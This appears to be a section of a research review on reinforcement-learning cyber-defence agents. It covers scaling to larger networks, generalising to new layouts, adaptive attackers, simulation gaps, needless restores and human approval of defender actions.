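CAGE-2 gives the blue agent four bits of observation and eleven actions per machine, plus two other actions. With the same design, a network of 1,000 machines would need 4,000 bits and 11,002 actions.

Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026), in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, trained PPO defenders on simulated Yawning Titan networks of 2 to 50 nodes. The nodes formed a chain, and a scripted attacker spread along it with attacks that never failed. They compared the usual reward, which penalises the defender for each compromised node and for some actions, with a sparse reward that gives +1 when no node is compromised and −1 when all of them are. The table shows the average number of compromised nodes in the 50-node network over 25 training runs.

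| Reward | Red always moves first | Blue always moves first | Order varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 10.05 | 6.71 | 31.44 |
| Sparse | 0.90 | 0.81 | 18.04 |

With a fixed turn order, the sparse reward kept the intrusion to less than one node on average, even at this size. When the order varied, red could sometimes move twice in a row, and blue lost 18 nodes. The agents had trained under the same type of turn order they faced in the test, so unfamiliarity does not explain the loss. Up to 20 nodes, the sparse reward kept the average over all three orders below one node. Size therefore hurt the defence mostly when timing was also unpredictable, as it is in a real network.

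Defenders take longer to train on larger networks, and adversarial training multiplies the added time. Bates and colleagues raised the training length fivefold between 2 and 50 nodes. A double-oracle run of twenty rounds, as in the section on learning red agents, trains about sixty policies, so any such increase applies about sixty times. Searching for the worst false reading also gets harder, because red has 1,024 possible false reports on five captured machines, about a million on ten, and about a trillion on twenty. Inversion, the method that undoes false readings in training records, already slowed training significantly at 100 nodes.

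Britain's Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence programme, funded by the government's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, reported in 2024 that its trained defenders had protected networks of up to about twenty nodes. It noted that real networks can have hundreds or thousands.

### Machines that come and go

In CAGE-2, each bit of the observation always describes the same property of the same machine. A neural network trained on these bits learns facts specific to one machine, such as User3, and applies them to whatever machine later takes its place.

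*Beyond CAGE* tested this with three altered versions of the CAGE-2 network. One swapped the identities of four workstations, along with their operating systems and the routes they opened to the servers. Another swapped two enterprise servers. The third kept the machines the same but gave the attacker extra routes from the workstations to the servers. The defenders had no further training. Each score below is the sum of the average returns against both scripted attackers at three episode lengths.

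| Defender | Original network | Workstations swapped | Servers swapped | Extra routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote among 37 PPO networks | −57 | −166 | −172 | −71 |
| Single tuned PPO network | −73 | −95 | −166 | −74 |

The vote won second place in the original challenge but lost more than 100 points after either swap, partly because decoys depend on the operating system, so a decoy that blue had learned to place on one server no longer worked on the other. A simple rule that restores machines at every alarm stayed within a few percent of its old score, but that score was already poor, at −824. The researchers consider the swaps less realistic than the extra routes, since an owner usually knows which machine is which, but they acknowledge that even sophisticated organisations struggle to keep an accurate inventory.

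The main remedy is a policy whose structure does not depend on the number or order of machines. *Entity-based Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Symes Thompson, Mavroudis and colleagues, 2024) gives the defender a list of nodes instead of one long row of bits, so a new machine adds one entry to the list. The same small neural network encodes every node, and a Transformer (the architecture behind language models) lets the nodes' encodings influence one another. The policy then chooses a type of action and a node from the list.

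These agents trained in Yawning Titan on random networks of one size and were tested on 1,000 random networks of each size, with no further training. The score is the average percentage of nodes that red does not hold. An agent trained on 10 nodes scored 97.59 on 40-node networks, and one trained on 40 nodes scored 97.60, so both lost about one node on average. The agent trained on 20 nodes lost almost twice as many on the 40-node networks, and the agent trained on 40 nodes scored only 16 in its worst episode on a 10-node network. A standard PPO agent struggled to learn at all when the layout changed every episode.

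Graph-based agents work on a similar principle but also receive the connections between machines. KEEP, the agent in *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025), represents the network as a graph throughout, whereas earlier agents compressed it into a row of numbers and lost information. *General Autonomous Cybersecurity Defense* (2025) combines graph encodings with PPO and trains on many network layouts against several attackers. *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* (Dudman, 2025) describes extensions that let an existing agent defend CAGE-4 segments of different sizes without retraining.

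A defender that can handle new network layouts may still fail against an attacker who adapts. Symes Thompson and colleagues used one fixed attacker that picks its targets at random. The graph-based defender on CAGE-4 could handle varying networks, but Trident still beat it badly. The British programme has come closest to testing defenders against both new layouts and adaptive attackers. It trained populations of red and blue agents against each other on networks written by a language model and checked by specialists, and kept 20 networks for testing. Blue agents trained on 20 layouts did better on the unseen ones than those trained on one or five. However, they all faced the same existing population of red agents, and the programme calls this analysis rudimentary. A stricter test would train a new red agent against the finished defender on the new layouts, but apparently nobody has published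 one.

### Attackers with new abilities

A simulated opponent can use only the moves its designers gave it. *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees* (Potteiger, Samaddar and Koutsoukos, 2026) gives red two new moves in CAGE-2. The first floods a machine with traffic, which disrupts its services and can distract blue, although red cannot advance on that machine during the flood. The second is a stealthy exploit that Monitor detects 10% of the time, compared with 95% for ordinary exploits. An unopposed B-line attack takes over four machines. The chance that Monitor misses all four exploits is 0.05⁴, or about 6 in a million, if they are ordinary and 0.9⁴, or 66%, if they are stealthy.

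Nobody had written a script for these moves, so the researchers trained an attacker to use them. The attacker learned poorly with CAGE-2's own reward, because the reward for a long plan arrives late. The researchers then used a behaviour tree, which divides a goal into smaller tasks and tracks which are complete. The attacker earned reward for flooding three machines, for moving from the workstations to an enterprise server, for moving on to the operational server, and for repeating Impact there. In the full version, the attacker's neural network also received its current stage in the tree as an input.

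The table shows KEEP's results against this attacker before and after retraining. Success is the average share of steps in which red took the operational server offline.

| Red's extra moves | Red's success before | KEEP's return before | Red's success after | KEEP's return after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −42.1 | 0 | −35.9 |
| Flooding | 0.43 | −392.4 | 0 | −21.3 |
| Stealthy exploit | 0.71 | −757.5 | 0.08 | −55.2 |
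| Both | 0.63 | −894.1 | 0 | −39.7 |

KEEP trained against B-line and Meander as well as the new attacker, to maintain its performance against those two. Its return against B-line fell from −14.9 to between −17.8 and −24.9 after retraining, a small loss compared with its improvement against the new attacker. But the test used the same attacker that KEEP had trained against, so a newly trained one might still beat it.

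The results against the Cardiff University agent suggest that new moves are only part of the danger. With no new moves, an attacker trained with the behaviour tree succeeded in 66% of steps against it, while one trained with CAGE-2's reward succeeded in 3%. The defender already had this weakness, but it took a better-trained attacker to exploit it. The researchers could not retrain this defender, because it uses a hand-written rule to choose between two policies.

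Rice and colleagues found something similar on CAGE-4. They kept the standard attacker's moves but changed how often it chose each one, so that it gained root faster and spent more time disrupting the machines it held. KEEP's return fell from −187 to −1,116, and the return of H-MARL Expert, a hierarchical defender, fell from −136 to −843.

An expert can write a behaviour tree for a new ability only if they can already describe the ability and a plausible way to use it. Retraining can therefore prepare blue for a newly discovered attack tool, but not for one that nobody has thought of.

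### Several defenders and their messages

A large network can be divided among several agents, as CAGE-4 does with five. *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (2025) describes the CAGE-4 network as a headquarters, two deployed military networks, and a contractor's network where the attacker starts. The attacker can also gain machines when a simulated user falls for a phishing email. The rules on which zones may communicate change between the mission's three phases.

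Blue agents can send each other short messages. In *Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Network Defense* (2024), an agent whose decoy attracts a visitor broadcasts the visitor's identity in 8 bits, three of them for the subnet and four for the machine. The agent responsible for that machine then knows the machine may be compromised. Sending messages had some benefit over not sending them. Red mostly scans within its own subnets, so each defender can work largely alone.

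Messages also give an attacker a new way to mislead the defenders. If red captures the machine that runs one blue agent, it can report a healthy server as compromised and get a teammate to restore it. Authentication would not help, because the message does come from that agent's machine. Red could also trigger a warning by touching a decoy, but unless it can forge its address, the warning exposes only a machine red already holds. *Canaries and Whistles* (2023) studies a similar threat in an earlier CAGE challenge, where malware takes over drones in a swarm and the remaining defenders have to win them back. In one of the paper's defenders, agents broadcast their chosen actions over a 16-bit channel.

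Training against false messages seems to take little compute if only one agent is captured. An 8-bit message has 256 possible values, so the training program could try every message that agent could send and train the receiver on the most harmful one. But if all four teammates were lying, there would be about 4.3 billion combinations. A simpler safeguard is to let a message prompt an inspection but never a Restore, which takes one extra step. The designer can also leave messages out if they bring little benefit. There seems to be no published test of false messages against CAGE-4 defenders.

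### Where the simulator is wrong

Hicks and colleagues divide the difference between simulation and reality into two parts. The *virtualisation gap* is the difference between simulated and real machines, users and attackers. The *modelling gap* arises when a designer turns a continuous, disorderly network into steps, observations, actions and rewards.

Some attacks are possible only in the simulator. Specialists at Hicks and colleagues' workshop complained of "magic" observations, such as a direct list of the compromised machines, which no real sensor could supply. A defender trained to withstand false data in such an observation has learned to resist an attack on a sensor that does not exist.

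Other attacks are possible only in the real network. A real Restore takes minutes, and an intruder who knows this can start a false alarm on one machine and attack another while blue is busy.

CAGE-4 does represent the duration of actions, but Rice and colleagues found that if an agent receives an order while its previous action is still running, the simulator discards the order without an error message. If the order was a Restore, the simulator still deducts one point. The challenge's documented observation does not include whether an agent is busy. The two leading defenders avoid this problem because their own code reads that information directly from the simulator. When Rice and colleagues switched this check off, KEEP lost another 99.6 points per episode and H-MARL Expert another 146.0. In H-MARL Expert's case, the actions that ran were identical, so a designer could mistake the lower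 score for a change in security.

CAGE-2 also gives the defender no way to disconnect a machine or patch a vulnerable service, both of which human operators do routinely. *Towards Production-Worthy Simulation for Autonomous Cyber Operations* (Tholl, Rivest and colleagues, 2025) added Patch, Isolate and Unisolate actions and removed the decoys. A PPO agent still learned a policy about as good as in the original simulator. Nobody trained an attacker against the new actions, so it is unknown whether one could trick the agent into disconnecting healthy servers.

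### Evidence from emulated and physical networks

Training on real software would close much of the gap, but it is slow. *Beyond CAGE* cites a project in which one episode on a small virtual network took 20 to 30 minutes. Training the sixty policies in a twenty-round double-oracle run requires 900,000 episodes of 100 steps, which at that speed would take 34 to 51 years on a single copy of the network. Running many copies in parallel would shorten the time but not reduce the total cost of computing.

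*FOE-Dreamer* (2026) trains a defender entirely in an emulated network with real services, real vulnerabilities and simulated users. Its title uses the term "deployment-efficient" learning, meaning that the agent should need little interaction with the network. *FOE-Dreamer* distinguishes this emulated network from a production network with real attackers and users.

Most projects train the agent in a simulator and then transfer it. Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026), in *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, transferred theirs to a virtual company network of 37 machines run by the Swedish Defence Research Agency. The earlier emulated tests they found had used fewer than ten hosts. An automated attacker worked for two hours, about as long as it needed to reach its goals unopposed, while simulated employees did their jobs. The defender read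 real alerts and could shut down a machine or cut it off from other subnets.

One of the trained agents stopped the attacker from completing its route and consistently achieved a lower combined cost of attack and disruption than a hand-written defender. The hand-written defender also blocked the attacker, but it disrupted a great deal of legitimate work by responding to every alert. Five people with experience in log analysis did the same job and had the lowest costs, mainly because they handled false alarms better. Nyberg and colleagues conclude that the approach has potential but needs significant work before it is practical.

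The British programme reports demonstrating an agent, trained in a simplified simulation, on physical equipment that included servers, laptops, sensors and a robot. During a live attack, the agent blocked specific connections from the offending machines at machine speed. The programme judged the agent's responses comparable to those of a human defender, but its published account gives three example responses and no success rate. Hicks and colleagues mention that the programme also tried to move an agent from the simulator PrimAITE to PalisAIDE, an environment of virtual machines and hardware. The move had some success but took significant engineering effort.

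No attacker in these tests trained against the particular defender or falsified its logs. Testing at this level of realism is also slow, since 1,000 two-hour episodes would occupy a single network for 83 days. If a team runs only 20 episodes and loses none, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 14%.

### Restoring healthy machines

An agent trained under constant attack may restore too many healthy machines on a network where attacks are rare. Suppose an alert fires for 95% of compromised machines and 1% of healthy ones. If red controls one machine in ten during training, about 91% of alerts are genuine, and restoring the flagged machine is sensible. If red controls one machine in a thousand on a live network, only about 9% of alerts are genuine, so about ten out of eleven restores would be of healthy machines. Training against falsified observations can make this worse, because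 blue also learns to give less weight to readings that indicate a machine is clean.

Even without such hardening, defenders make many mistakes. Only 45.6% of KEEP's Restores on CAGE-4 were correct by its designers' criterion. Rice and colleagues also found that Restore penalties made up 41.4% of KEEP's total loss. A hand-written rule reached 65.2% by the same criterion and recovered more machines, but it scored far worse overall when it sent orders to busy agents, because the simulator penalized every order.

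Changing the reward helps to some extent. On the CAGE-2 network, Bates and colleagues rewarded agents only for keeping red in the user subnet and off every machine. These agents used Restore more sparingly than agents with the standard reward, although nothing penalised them for using it. Per episode, red gained root on enterprise servers 1.31 times, compared with 21.80 under the standard reward. However, red took the operational server offline 0.28 times instead of 0.03, which an owner might consider a bad exchange.

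The owner should therefore measure service to users separately from the reward. Useful measures are the number of healthy machines that blue restored or disconnected, the length of each interruption, and the share of legitimate requests that succeeded. The tests should include both quiet episodes and episodes in which red tries only to provoke mistakes.

*COHORT* (Frydman, Zilberman and colleagues, 2026) builds such a check into a system of language-model agents that propose changes to firewalls, switches and other equipment. The system applies each change to an emulated network running real vendor software, repeats the original attack, and tests whether local and internet connections still work. Of 1,782 attempts, 46.7% hindered the attack and kept both connections working, compared with 10.7% for a single language-model agent. The attacker followed a fixed sequence and could not react to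 the changes, and two connection tests can't show that every business service kept working.

### Limited powers and human approval

A network's owner can reduce the harm from mistakes and manipulation by limiting what the agent may do on its own. If the agent may restore at most two servers an hour, an intruder who completely controls its observations can cause only two needless restores an hour. But the intruder can use up that allowance with false alarms and then attack a third server. When the allowance runs out, the agent should therefore hand the decision to a person rather than do nothing.

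People did best in Nyberg and colleagues' test, and Frydman and colleagues leave it to people to install approved changes. The British programme expects that people will need to be involved to build trust in safety-critical military use. It also points out that skilled defenders are scarce and that armed forces often can't station them beside every system.

Approval takes time, and a decision can lose its value quickly. The slowest agent in *Beyond CAGE* needed 28 milliseconds per decision. In the first section's example episode, waiting one step for approval would force blue to use Restore on User3 instead of the less disruptive Remove.

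A compromise is to let the agent isolate a machine at once but ask a person before rebuilding it. In Tholl and colleagues' simulator, isolation stops red from using the machine but doesn't remove red's access, so it delays the attack without ending it. The simulator deducts 0.4 points for isolating an enterprise server. If that penalty applies at every step while blue waits for approval, three steps lose 1.2 points, more than the one point CAGE-2 deducts for Restore. Human approval is then worthwhile only if it comes quickly or prevents enough needless rebuilds.

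The person also needs a reliable way to overrule the agent. Rice and colleagues added a scripted supervisor to the two CAGE-4 defenders and compared sending its orders immediately with holding them until the agent was free. Against the attacker that focused on disruption, holding the orders raised the score by 173 points per episode for KEEP and 316 for H-MARL Expert, because the simulator discarded orders that arrived while an agent was busy. An operator's control panel should show whether an agent is busy, queue orders the agent cannot yet carry out, and confirm when each order takes effect.
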